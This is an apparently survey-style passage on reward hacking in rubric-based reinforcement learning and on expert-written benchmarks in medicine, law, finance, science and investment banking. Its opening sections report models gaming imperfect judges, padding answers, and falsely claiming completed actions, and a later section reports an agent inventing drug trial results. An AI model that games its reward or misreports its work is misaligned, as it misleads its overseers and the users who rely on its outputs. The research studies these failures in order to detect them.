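Reward hacking, or gaming, means a model raises its reward without doing better work. An agent might claim to have sent an email it never sent, or fill a report with material that matches the criteria but doesn't help the reader. This can happen without any intent, because GRPO makes such an output more likely if the judge happens to reward it.

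In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the rise in reward during training reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write answers in medicine and science. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues also used, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On answers written before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a panel of three frontier models on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of the criteria in both fields.

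Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The next table shows what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of these rejected verdicts are ordinary mistakes by the judge, so the increase in them is stronger evidence of gaming than their level. HealthBench scores also suggest gaming. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the score was still rising when training ended, and reached 0.316.

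Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. The examples here are invented and use the earlier question about a cold:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them, such as recommending rest but not fluids.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. "See a doctor if you get worse" might count as naming the warning symptoms.
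- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related but different claim. An answer that says antibiotics have side effects might get credit for saying they don't work against a cold virus.

The judge's instructions already required every part of a criterion to be met. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

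### When padding satisfies the rubric

A model can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original. The panel of frontier models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, also without the rubric, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

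The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight depends on whether an answer contains something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% on whether its claims are true or it avoids something undesirable. An answer about a cold that lists forty symptoms and five disclaimers can therefore score higher than one that names just the three symptoms that matter. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

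This evidence is correlational, because the team did not retrain the model with a better-balanced rubric. The panel's judgement without a rubric may also be wrong. But language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and here they preferred the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result. The HealthBench score did not reveal the problem, possibly because about three quarters of its weight also rewards answers for including something.

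### CHERRL: planting a preference in the judge

With ordinary judges, researchers rarely know exactly which mistake a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test called CHERRL, in which they plant a known preference:

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

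Here b is 1 if the answer has a particular feature and 0 otherwise. The feature is certain words, good wishes to the reader, self-praise in the answer, or a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each preference on medical questions from HealthBench and on instruction-following tasks. They tested the medical models on HealthBench and the instruction-following models on IFBench. Gaming began when the rewarded feature became common among high-scoring answers and the training reward diverged from the rubric score.

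| Planted preference | Medicine: gaming began at step | HealthBench | Instructions: gaming began at step | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 42.8 | – | 31.7 |
| None | – | 47.4 | – | 33.3 |
| Certain words | 91 | 44.4 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Good wishes | 68 | 43.2 | no gaming | – |
| Fixed layout | no gaming | – | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 478 | 23.7 |

Gaming occurred in six of the eight settings, and every affected model did worse than the one trained without a planted preference. Self-praise did the most damage and appeared last. Wang and colleagues think it appeared late because good answers rarely contained it at first. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so training on the rubric initially discouraged it. Certain words and good wishes were about equally common in good and poor answers.

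The half-point bonus is large, worth as much as half of a full rubric. The experiment therefore shows how gaming develops once a judge has a strong preference, not how often it happens with ordinary judges. Models discovered the features in a similar order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for gaming by comparing answers from different stages of training. It had no information about the planted preferences, but its best version dated the start of gaming to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed gaming in three of the six runs. All six runs contained gaming, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

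### Remedies and the evidence for them

Negative criteria are the obvious remedy for padding, but there is still little evidence that they work. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes research-agent rubrics in which every criterion is labelled explicit, implicit or negative. DR Tulu adds negative criteria during training, but Shao and colleagues tested them only together with the positive criteria it also adds. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score didn't change. In Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis, the share of absence-based criteria that the model met fell from 51.6% to 49.6% during training even though the reward included them, so a few such criteria with little weight are evidently not enough.

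A veto prevents an agent from making up for a harmful action by doing everything else well. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* includes such a veto in its reward, but the effect of the veto alone has not been measured. As with Tian and colleagues' veto for misread images, a single grading mistake can remove an attempt's entire reward.

Of these remedies, replacing criteria that no longer distinguish between attempts has the best experimental support, with a gain of up to 2 points in DR Tulu. CompoWorld keeps the same criteria but gives more reward for those that few attempts in the group meet. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* instead describes selecting tasks on which trial attempts had different outcomes.

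How widely a criterion's scores vary and how rarely attempts meet it are imperfect guides to whether it is useful. If the judge gives random verdicts on a vague criterion, the scores will vary widely, so DR Tulu's filter could keep it. If the judge mistakenly passes just one attempt on a difficult criterion, CompoWorld's weighting would amplify the mistake. A criterion that every attempt meets may still be worth keeping if it prevents a dangerous fault from returning. DR Tulu partly avoids losing such criteria because its initial criteria stay in use.

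The remedy for false claims of completion is to inspect the result. CoreCraft's judge grades only the agent's final response, even though some of the agent's tools change records in the simulated shop. Raghavendra and colleagues gave their judge the finished patch but not the agent's reasoning, because earlier research had found that reasoning can unduly influence a verifier. Experiments with the Universal Verifier and VeriCUA suggest that inspection makes verdicts more accurate, but they didn't include training agents on those verdicts.

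Developers can also stop training before gaming does much harm. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the team calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answers without it:

Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

The average is per token (a word or part of a word). Δ is normally negative and moves towards 0 as the model learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's scores peaked. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, by contrast, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had begun to fall.

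Any remedy that slows learning will also delay gaming, so a fair test has to distinguish less gaming from slower learning. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to new questions. It tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. It also checks that the full rubric score still rises on the training task.

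### Does a more accurate verifier train a better agent?

For written answers, the evidence suggests that a stronger judge helps. Mahmoud and colleagues found that using one led to a higher HealthBench score and reduced the decline in overall quality in medicine from 2.26 points to 0.95. They ran each set-up only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

For research agents, a stronger judge seems to help less. Shao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini to judge, then replaced both with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from. After 1,000 steps, the average had risen by 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B and by 5.7 with the stronger models. This judge also graded text and did not have to check what an agent had done to a file or database.

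None of these experiments on agents that act in software compares training with a more accurate verifier to training with a less accurate one. Speed is one obstacle. *Agent-R²* rejects a judge that uses tools to inspect the work as too slow for reinforcement learning, and uses a multimodal model without tools instead.

A verifier's accuracy on ordinary runs may also be a poor guide to how well it works in training. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria before training, but the panel unanimously rejected 15–28% of the criteria it newly credited during training. The two figures measure different sets of verdicts, but training favors outputs that the verifier rates highly, including those it overrates. A verifier that makes few mistakes can therefore still be a bad source of rewards if an agent can trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

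A direct test would be to train the same agent on the same tasks and rubrics with two verifiers, one that reads only the final message and one that inspects the files and accounts. People or executable checks not involved in the training would then grade both agents. Each setup would need several training runs, since a difference of a few points between single runs could be due to chance.

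## Which professions have been tested on written advice?

A cancer patient asking about vitamin C infusions does not mention treatment guidelines, and a lawyer asking how to defend a client does not name the relevant precedent, so a rubric can reward an answer for including them only if someone who knows the field has put them in the criteria. The survey by Chen and colleagues puts such criteria in their own category because they come from professional standards, such as statutes and financial guidelines, rather than from the user's instructions or faults in earlier outputs. Since the judge can read the whole answer, most of the difficulty is in writing good criteria.

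### How experts write criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covers chemistry, physics, management consulting and finance. A third benchmark, *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026), consists of questions about pancreatic cancer.

All three benchmarks recruited people with formal qualifications or long experience. PRBench's 182 contributors passed a CV check and a qualification test. Those in law have a law degree, and those in finance have a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst certificate or at least six years of experience. ProfBench's 38 contributors generally needed a doctorate from a leading university for chemistry and physics, or several years at a consulting firm or large bank for the business fields. ProfBench labels its business tasks "MBA", but only seven of the 38 hold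 that degree. PanCanBench's criteria come from oncology fellows, doctors training as cancer specialists.

PRBench's rules for writing criteria resemble those of Patel and colleagues for generated media. Each criterion should cover one point, include the information the judge needs and not overlap with any other. Together, the criteria should also describe a perfect answer. A second expert reviews and edits each rubric, and an automated check looks for rule violations.

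ProfBench bars its contributors from using language models at any stage. They write a justification for every criterion, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. PanCanBench, by contrast, uses models as editors:

1. Two fellows independently write a rubric for the same question.
2. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 grade the same answers with each rubric. If their scores differ by more than 20 points out of 100, GPT-4.1 rewrites the rubric to make it clearer.
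3. A model merges the two rubrics, combining criteria that mean the same thing and keeping the rest.
4. A third fellow decides which criteria to keep and how many points each is worth.

For example, one criterion originally said only that high-dose vitamin C has not been proven to help against cancer. One grader gave full points to an answer because it did not support vitamin C, while the other gave none because the answer never said that the evidence was inconclusive. The new wording requires the answer to state the lack of proof explicitly. Agreement between two models suggests that the wording is clear, but they could agree on a medically wrong criterion, so the third fellow's review is still necessary.

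A PRBench expert weights a criterion by first choosing one of six levels and then a number within its range. "Critically important" covers 8 to 10 points, "important" 4 to 7 and "slightly important" 1 to 3, with matching negative levels for faults. Akyürek and colleagues expect this to produce more consistent numbers than picking them directly. ProfBench has four levels, worth 1 to 4 points.

In PRBench, experts then reviewed the finished criteria for tasks they had not written, and accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. If that rate applied to the whole benchmark, experts would object to about 1,200 of its criteria. Reviewers who start from a finished list may also overlook missing criteria. Having two people write separately, as PanCanBench did, is more likely to reveal such gaps.

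A ProfBench contributor spends 10 to 20 hours on each task, so the 80 tasks took 800 to 1,600 hours, not counting the reviewers' work. This works out to 20 to 40 minutes per criterion, including the time to think of the question and grade three sample answers. The research-report rubrics of Sharma and colleagues took more than an hour per criterion.

A model can write criteria much faster, but the criteria may be too easy to meet. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 write criteria from the same guidelines as the fellows and similar sample answers. With GPT-5's criteria, the 22 tested models scored 17.9 points higher on average, and the best one reached 95.2%. Eighteen of the models moved by at most one place in the ranking. Model-written criteria may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but they would make the advice look better to a patient than it is.

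### PRBench: law and finance

PRBench has 500 law questions with 9,092 criteria and 600 finance questions with 10,264, for a total of 19,356 criteria. The experts based the questions on their own work or on what clients ask them. About 30% of the questions come at the end of a longer conversation with an open model.

In one legal question, a police officer in New Hampshire searched a man's house without a warrant and arrested him in his driveway for filming. Prosecutors charged him with felony wiretapping because the video had sound, and his lawyer asks for the best defence before trial. One criterion, worth 10 points, requires the answer to cite Glik v. Cunniffe "as the prevailing law in the First Circuit". To write this, the expert had to know that New Hampshire is in the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court region, and that the court's 2011 decision in Glik recognized a right to film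 the police in public. Another criterion gives 5 points for noting that New Hampshire's wiretapping law differs from that of Massachusetts, where Glik arose, so an answer that says only that people may film the police would meet neither criterion.

One of the finance questions concerns a bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which divides the assets it can quickly turn into cash by the net payments it would face in 30 days of stress. A bank with 120 million in such assets and 100 million in net payments has a ratio of 120%. The user wants to keep the ratio above the legal minimum after a shock to government bonds, without a forced sale of assets. One criterion awards 7 points for stating whether each proposed step raises the assets or lowers the payments, which would let a colleague check the reasoning step by step.

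The experts did not always follow their own rules. One finance criterion gives 10 points for naming four separate measures, so an answer that names only three earns nothing for it. In the legal rubric, three criteria worth 8 points each concern the same argument, that the officer could not reasonably expect that nobody was recording him, so an answer that omits it loses 24 points.

Each criterion belongs to one of 11 categories. Law and finance share four: practical utility, handling uncertainty, additional insight and instruction following. Four more apply only to law: legal accuracy, application of the law to the facts, correct procedure, and disclosure of risks and ethical limits. The other three apply only to finance: financial accuracy, transparency of the process, and disclosure of financial and regulatory risks.

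PRBench uses the usual rubric score but applies the cut-off at zero only to a model's average over all questions. A harmful answer with a score of −0.4 therefore lowers the average more than a useless one with a score of 0. To compare categories, the team needed another formula, because some questions have only negative criteria in a category, and the usual denominator would then be zero:

score = (points earned − N) / (P − N)

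P is the sum of the positive weights and N is the sum of the negative ones. The worst possible answer scores 0 and the best scores 1. The result is the same as if the expert had rephrased every fault as a merit. That rephrasing raised the score of the answer about the cold from 0.3 to 0.5.

In November 2025, the best of 20 models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the questions, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37, from GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro. Those scores are low partly because the harder half consists of the questions on which the tested models did worst. A model that led on both the full set and the harder half would have scored about 0.63 on the easier half.

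### ProfBench: chemistry, physics, consulting and finance

ProfBench has 20 tasks in each of its four fields. Contributors wrote tasks that they might give a junior colleague and that call for a report of several pages. They also wrote about 2,450 criteria and applied each to answers from three models, which produced human verdicts on 7,347 response-criterion pairs. About 63% of the criteria concern reasoning, 34% the retrieval of facts and 3% style.

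In a chemistry task, the user adds sodium hydroxide to a mixture of acetic and formic acid. One criterion requires the pH at the point where the base has neutralized both acids to be "9.05±0.05". Someone who remembers only that pH 7 is neutral would get this wrong. Neutralization turns the acids into acetate and formate, which react weakly with water and release hydroxide ions (OH⁻). Their concentration is roughly:

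[OH⁻] = √(K₁C₁ + K₂C₂)

K₁ and K₂ measure how strongly acetate and formate react with water, and C₁ and C₂ are their concentrations. The initial 100 ml of liquid requires 120 ml of sodium hydroxide solution, so C₁ is 0.227 and C₂ is 0.045 moles per litre. With standard values for the constants, the hydroxide concentration is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a pH of 9.05. As with the sodium bicarbonate question, the judge only has to look for the number, so Wang and colleagues give it the answer and the criterion without the question.

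Some finance criteria require a different kind of knowledge. In a task about IFFIm, an organization that sells bonds to raise money for vaccines, one criterion is "States that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could negatively impact IFFIm's rating profile." The person who wrote it had to know that rating agencies consider how much cash a borrower keeps in reserve, and that a lower rating makes borrowing more expensive.

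GPT-5 had the highest overall score in the 2025 tests, at 65.9%. The best open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 54.9%. GPT-5 scored 80.0% in consulting, 70.6% in chemistry, 63.7% in finance and 49.3% in physics. With minimal reasoning, it scored 14 points lower in chemistry but 2 points higher in physics, though the physics difference may be due to chance.

The consulting score may be high because some tasks spell out the method. In one task, a company offers science classes in Hong Kong, and the user specifies the price, the number of seats, every discount and how to calculate the processing fee. One criterion checks that the fee is 5% of net tuition plus HK$5 per paid seat, which comes to about HK$159 per class hour. Meeting this criterion takes careful arithmetic but little knowledge of consulting.

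The results come from the 40 public tasks, so if the fields are equally represented, each field's score is based on only ten. A model's score on a single task can also vary widely between attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 11.2 and 63.8 in 16 attempts at one chemistry task. Wang and colleagues average over all 16, which reduces the effect of this variation but can't make up for the small number of tasks.

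### Medicine: one disease in depth

HealthBench covers medicine broadly, but Zhao and colleagues found only one conversation in it directly about pancreatic cancer. PanCanBench has 282 questions on the disease, with 3,130 criteria. The questions come from patients and relatives who contacted the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, an American charity, whose staff removed personal details.

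OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score, at 82.3%, followed by Grok 4 at 80.4% and GPT-5 at 78.4%. The lowest score was 46.5%. Claude models did worst among the commercial ones, mainly because their answers were short and left out points the rubrics required.

A rubric can't list every false statement a model might make, so Zhao and colleagues checked facts separately. A program split each answer into single claims, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them with web search. A claim counted as false only if both models rejected it. By this measure, 53.8% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, contained an error, compared with 6.0% each for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although o3 had the best rubric score, it made errors more often than OpenAI's other models in the test.

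In one of its errors, Llama described stage III pancreatic cancer as cancer that has spread to distant organs, which is stage IV. Doctors generally consider stage IV incurable, but some patients with stage III can still have treatment that aims at a cure. A patient who believed Llama might give up that treatment.

The lowest error rates are less informative than they seem. In a test on 100 answers, the method wrongly flagged 5.8% of those without errors. If the same rate applies to all models, a model that never made a mistake would still appear to have errors in about 6% of its answers. The method may also favour GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they are less likely to reject false claims that they would make themselves.

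### Health-SCORE: reusing doctors' criteria

Writing new criteria for every disease would be expensive, so Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, try to reuse those in HealthBench. Their method is for training and prompting models, not a new benchmark. The team, at the health-services company Optum, took the criteria for tasks with health data, such as summarizing laboratory results. They grouped these by underlying principle, helped by software that measures similarity in meaning. For example, a criterion against inventing laboratory results and one for reporting a patient's details accurately both require the answer to keep to the evidence. After domain experts reviewed the groups, 29 general criteria remained.

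Not all of them suit every question, so a language model rates the relevance of each from 1 to 5 and keeps only those with high ratings. The reward is:

r = (positive criteria met − negative criteria met) / number of criteria kept

Suppose the model keeps four positive criteria and one negative one. An answer that meets three of the positive criteria and commits the fault described in the negative one scores (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. The best possible answer scores only 0.8, but this makes no difference to GRPO.

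Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 with this reward and tested them with the physicians' original criteria. They did better than models trained with fixed general criteria or with criteria GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and about as well as models trained on the physicians' criteria. They also had the best results on CSEDB, a Chinese medical test in English translation, so the gain is not limited to HealthBench.

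The general criteria can also go into the prompt, as advice to a model with no special training. Selection matters here too, as GPT-5 scored 0.597 on the health-data questions with the relevant criteria in its prompt and 0.486 with all 29. Choosing the relevant criteria may avoid part of the loss that Gunjal and colleagues found with generic ones.

Training weights every criterion equally, so it penalizes an invented laboratory value as much as a badly structured note, although a physician would consider the invented value far more serious.

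### Where the professions differ

The next table lists the number of criteria and the best reported scores. For ProfBench, it gives the scores of GPT-5, the best model overall. The HealthBench score is the one Wang and colleagues cite for GPT-5.

| Profession | Benchmark | Authors of the criteria | Criteria | Score and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | HealthBench | 262 physicians | 48,562 | 67.2% (GPT-5, 2025) |
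| Pancreatic oncology | PanCanBench | oncology fellows | 3,130 | 82.3% (o3, published March 2026) |
| Law | PRBench | lawyers | 9,092 | 50% (November 2025) |
| Finance | PRBench | finance professionals | 10,264 | 51% (November 2025) |
| Finance | ProfBench | finance professionals | about 660 | 63.7% (GPT-5, 2025) |
| Consulting | ProfBench | consultants | about 610 | 80.0% (GPT-5, 2025) |
| Chemistry | ProfBench | chemists | about 520 | 70.6% (GPT-5, 2025) |
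| Physics | ProfBench | physicists | about 660 | 49.3% (GPT-5, 2025) |

The leading models all date from 2025, so the scores no longer show what the best models can do. The table also doesn't prove that models are better at oncology than at law, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, weighting and judge. Finance, for example, appears twice, with scores almost 13 points apart.

In medicine, a rubric can give more points for safety warnings than for answering the question. The PanCanBench question about vitamin C asks only whether there are studies that combine it with chemotherapy, but 25 of the 44 points are for saying that regulators have not approved it, that a leading set of guidelines does not recommend it and that the patient should talk to an oncologist. An answer with only these three warnings scores 0.57, while one that fully describes the trials, the mechanism and the possible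 harms but omits the warnings scores 0.43. The criterion about guidelines names a particular 2025 edition, so someone has to check it whenever a new edition appears.

Lawyers want an answer to apply the right rule from the right jurisdiction to the facts, then give the correct procedure. A sound general principle gets little credit if the answer relies on another state's law. Models that perform similarly overall can differ greatly in a specialty. On criteria about corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16.

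In finance, an answer needs exact figures and a calculation that others can check. ProfBench normally supplies the documents that a task is based on, but Wang and colleagues tested o3 without them. The next table gives o3's scores in percent.

| Field | With the documents | With web search instead | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60.9 | 55.8 | 43.4 |
| Consulting | 76.8 | 71.9 | 69.2 |
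| Chemistry | 61.8 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| Physics | 46.1 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

Scores in finance fell 17.5 points without the documents, compared with 6 to 8 points in the other fields. A company's quarterly income can't be derived from known constants the way a chemist can derive a pH. The models often asked the user for the missing figures, which is sensible in practice but earns few points.

Akyürek and colleagues found that, in both law and finance, models did relatively well at following instructions and giving practical advice. The models lost more points for inaccurate judgements and for reasoning that was incomplete or hard to follow, even where the conclusion was right. A colleague who has to sign such an answer can't verify it, though it may satisfy a client.

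Web search does not reliably solve these problems. On PRBench's harder legal questions, it raised o3's score from 0.352 to 0.398, but on the finance questions it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.266 to 0.207. These figures come from single runs. In PanCanBench, search made no significant difference to GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro on 40 questions that call for references. Some answers gained sources but lost facts that the same model had included without search, such as the phases of a clinical trial. Although 95.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links supported its claims, it met only 52.5% of the criteria that require references, often because it cited general websites where the rubric called for published research.

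### Professions, languages and legal systems with little coverage

None of the benchmarks in the table has a separate set of criteria for nursing, teaching, engineering, architecture or social work. Even within medicine, few diseases have a test as detailed as PanCanBench, which needed several specialists to cover one type of cancer.

PRBench and ProfBench are entirely in English, as are all but a small share of HealthBench's conversations. A model could do well on all three and still misread a contract in Portuguese or explain a diagnosis badly in Hindi.

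PRBench's 1,100 law and finance questions concern 114 countries and territories, an average of fewer than ten each. Many concern the United States, where the benchmark covers 47 states and territories, so most other legal systems can have only a few questions. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is another rubric-based test of legal practice, from a team that works mostly at Chinese companies and universities.

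The experts' backgrounds also limit what the criteria can cover. Of ProfBench's 38 experts, 31 are from the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, four from India and three from continental Europe. None are from Africa, Latin America or East Asia, although one consulting task is about opening a business in Hong Kong.

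## Which professions have been tested on finished work?

Much professional work produces files that other people use, such as financial models, slide decks or working code, whereas the benchmarks for written advice test text that someone reads. A colleague may change an assumption in a model to see how the result changes, and a manager may trace a figure to its source before a deck goes to a client. Rubrics for such work therefore need criteria for how a file is built as well as for what it contains.

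### Formulas, layout and links between files

In a spreadsheet, a typed number looks the same as a formula's result until someone changes an input. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to model one software company, Datadog, buying another, PagerDuty, with three ways of paying for it. The agent did the calculations in Python and wrote only the results into the spreadsheet, although it had already written a function for inserting formulas. If a banker changed the purchase price, nothing else in the file would change. The work scored 22 out of 100.

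The next table shows how often each kind of check is the main one in Dücker and colleagues' banking dataset. The examples are based on tasks in BankerToolBench, the source of the dataset.

| Kind of check | Share of criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 21.2% | Earnings per share equal net income divided by shares, within $0.05 |
| Layout and style | 16.5% | The deck uses the bank's blue colour palette |
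| Compare a figure with the brief or a source | 16.2% | The discount rate is 12% |
| Presence of required parts | 13.1% | The model has a sensitivity table |
| Agreement between sheets, slides or files | 9.2% | Revenue is the same on both slides that give it |
| Names and labels | 9.1% | The worksheet's tab reads "DCF" |
| Disclosures and argument | 5.2% | The deck includes the standard disclaimer |
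| Order of dates and periods | 5.0% | Forecast years follow one another without a gap |
| Accounting rules | 4.6% | Assets equal liabilities plus equity |

For about one criterion in six, the grader only has to compare a figure with a known value, as ProfBench's judge does when it checks the pH in a chemistry answer. Most of the others require redoing a calculation or looking at how the file is organized.

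Criteria about exact figures usually include a tolerance, because two careful bankers may start from slightly different data. A tolerance is of little help when the brief leaves an important assumption to the agent, since the rubric's writer can't know the right figure in advance. A criterion can still check consistency by requiring two slides to give the same revenue, whatever the revenue is. In one pitch deck, an agent gave a company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. The figures may refer to different periods, but a client who saw both would start to doubt the rest of the deck.

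### What BankerToolBench contains

BankerToolBench consists of 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do for senior colleagues. Bankers needed an average of five hours per task, and 21 hours for the longest. About a third of the tasks call for a spreadsheet alone, and another third for a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a PDF together. Lau and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Handshake AI, chose the mix of tasks by surveying bankers about how often they do each kind of work and how long it takes. Mergers and acquisitions account for 62 of the 100.

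Each task has a brief, a data room and a rubric. The data room holds the documents a banker would have, and the agent can also query a market data service, a database of US company filings and a source of company profiles. Every task has a fixed date in the past, and the tools return only information that was available then, so the right answers don't change as new results come out.

At least four bankers worked on each task. The first wrote the brief, did the work, compared the result with an agent's attempt and then wrote the rubric. The others reviewed everything. In total, 172 bankers spent more than 5,700 hours, or about 57 hours per task.

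Writing the rubrics was harder than the team had expected. Bankers reviewing the same deliverable pointed out very different flaws, and rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. The team therefore gave the bankers criteria drafted by a language model, target weights for each category and templates for common tasks. In a template for a leveraged buyout, for example, the banker only fills in values such as the company's debt. Templates make the rubrics more uniform, but a check missing from a template could be missing from every rubric based on it.

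The finished rubrics have 150 criteria on average. Each is worth 1 point ("nice to have"), 3 ("minor"), 5 ("major") or 10 ("critical"). Of the six categories, technical correctness has the largest target weight. The others are client readiness, instruction following, transparency, internal consistency, and risk and compliance. Dücker and colleagues' shorter rubrics come from a later version of the benchmark.

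### One merger model, from brief to score

In one task, a senior banker wants to propose to the defence company Raytheon (RTX) that it buy its competitor General Dynamics. The agent has to build a spreadsheet that shows whether the deal would raise Raytheon's earnings per share (accretive) or lower them (dilutive).

The brief specifies most of the assumptions. Raytheon pays a 20% premium over General Dynamics' share price. It pays 60% of the total price in new Raytheon shares and 40% in cash, nearly all of which it borrows. Cost savings equal 10% of the two companies' combined overheads. Three drop-down menus must let the user change the tax structure, the treatment of General Dynamics' existing debt and the accounting method. A table must show how the result varies with the premium and the proportion paid in stock. The brief also covers formatting details such as the number of decimals and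 the space between sections.

The next table compares a GPT-5.4-based agent's result with an experienced banker's. Income and share counts are in millions.

| | Banker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Combined net income | $9,567.1 | $9,671.0 |
| Shares after the deal | 1,722.2 | 1,708.0 |
| Earnings per share after the deal | $5.56 | $5.66 |
| Raytheon's earnings per share alone | $4.85 | $4.92 |
| Increase | 14.5% | 15.2% |

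The agent reached almost the same conclusion as the banker, but its work scored only 54 out of 100. Lau and colleagues published the verdicts on three of the 167 criteria, each worth 10 points:

- The total amount of money raised equals the total amount spent and is within 5% of $122.6 billion. The agent's figure was $119.3 billion, so it met the criterion.
- Every balance sheet balances. Raytheon's did not, because the agent had left out minority interest, the $1.8 billion share of its subsidiaries that belongs to other investors.
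- All calculated values are formulas. The agent had typed in Raytheon's net income as 6592, so it failed this criterion too.

This model would probably have passed if it had been checked only against an answer key with the final percentage. But its balance sheet doesn't balance, and a banker who sent the model on would have had to explain why.

The third criterion also shows a weakness of yes/no verdicts, which deduct the same points however serious the failure. In another task, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to value the ride-hailing company Uber and produced a workbook without a single formula. It lost 10 points, the same as the Raytheon model, where the grader cited one typed cell. The Uber workbook scored 44, so other criteria may have reflected some of the difference in severity.

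The Uber task also shows how a criterion can penalize a difference of opinion. One criterion, again worth 10 points, requires the company's total value to be within 5% of $84.5 billion, but the agent arrived at $174.7 billion. The brief sets the discount rate and the multiple of earnings for the final year, but not the growth of revenue or costs. The banker assumed revenue would grow by 7% a year, while the agent assumed about 13% at first, with costs falling as a share of revenue. Its forecast of operating earnings for 2031 was about twice the banker's. If nothing in the data room settled these assumptions, the agent lost the points for a judgement that the brief had left to it, although its forecast may still have been too optimistic.

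### From a passing score to a usable file

Lau and colleagues published tests of nine models in April 2026. GPT-5.4 scored highest, averaging 58.1%. What that score means depends on how someone wants to use the files, as the next table shows.

| Measure | Result for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Average rubric score | 58.1% |
| Deliverables that score above 80% | 16% |
| Tasks on which all three attempts score above 80% | 13% |
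| Deliverables that meet every critical criterion | 2% |

The team chose the 80% mark because it best predicted which deliverables bankers would call ready or nearly ready. In that part of the study, 21 bankers gave 172 ratings to work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without relying on the rubrics. They considered none of it ready to send as is, though more than half said they would use it as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*.

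The scores by category help to explain these results. GPT-5.4 earned 66% of the points for internal consistency but only 57% for technical correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on client readiness, at 63%, but its files looked better than they were, because it typed in most of the key values in its spreadsheets where a banker would expect formulas.

Lau and colleagues also had a language model find the first clear mistake in each of GPT-5.4's failed runs. The mistake was faulty code or a faulty formula in 41% of them and faulty reasoning in 27%. In one merger model, the agent added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting it from expenses. In another 13% of the failed runs, the agent made up missing information. In one of them, it had to compare several drugs and cite its sources. It found no documents on one drug and put invented trial results into the presentation,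 where a reader is less likely to notice them than an empty cell.

Some failures come from unwritten conventions. Scores rose significantly when bankers wrote into their instructions the definitions, reasoning patterns and layout that their colleagues would take for granted. Longer instructions can make an agent more useful to a banker, but writing them takes some of the time the agent is supposed to save.

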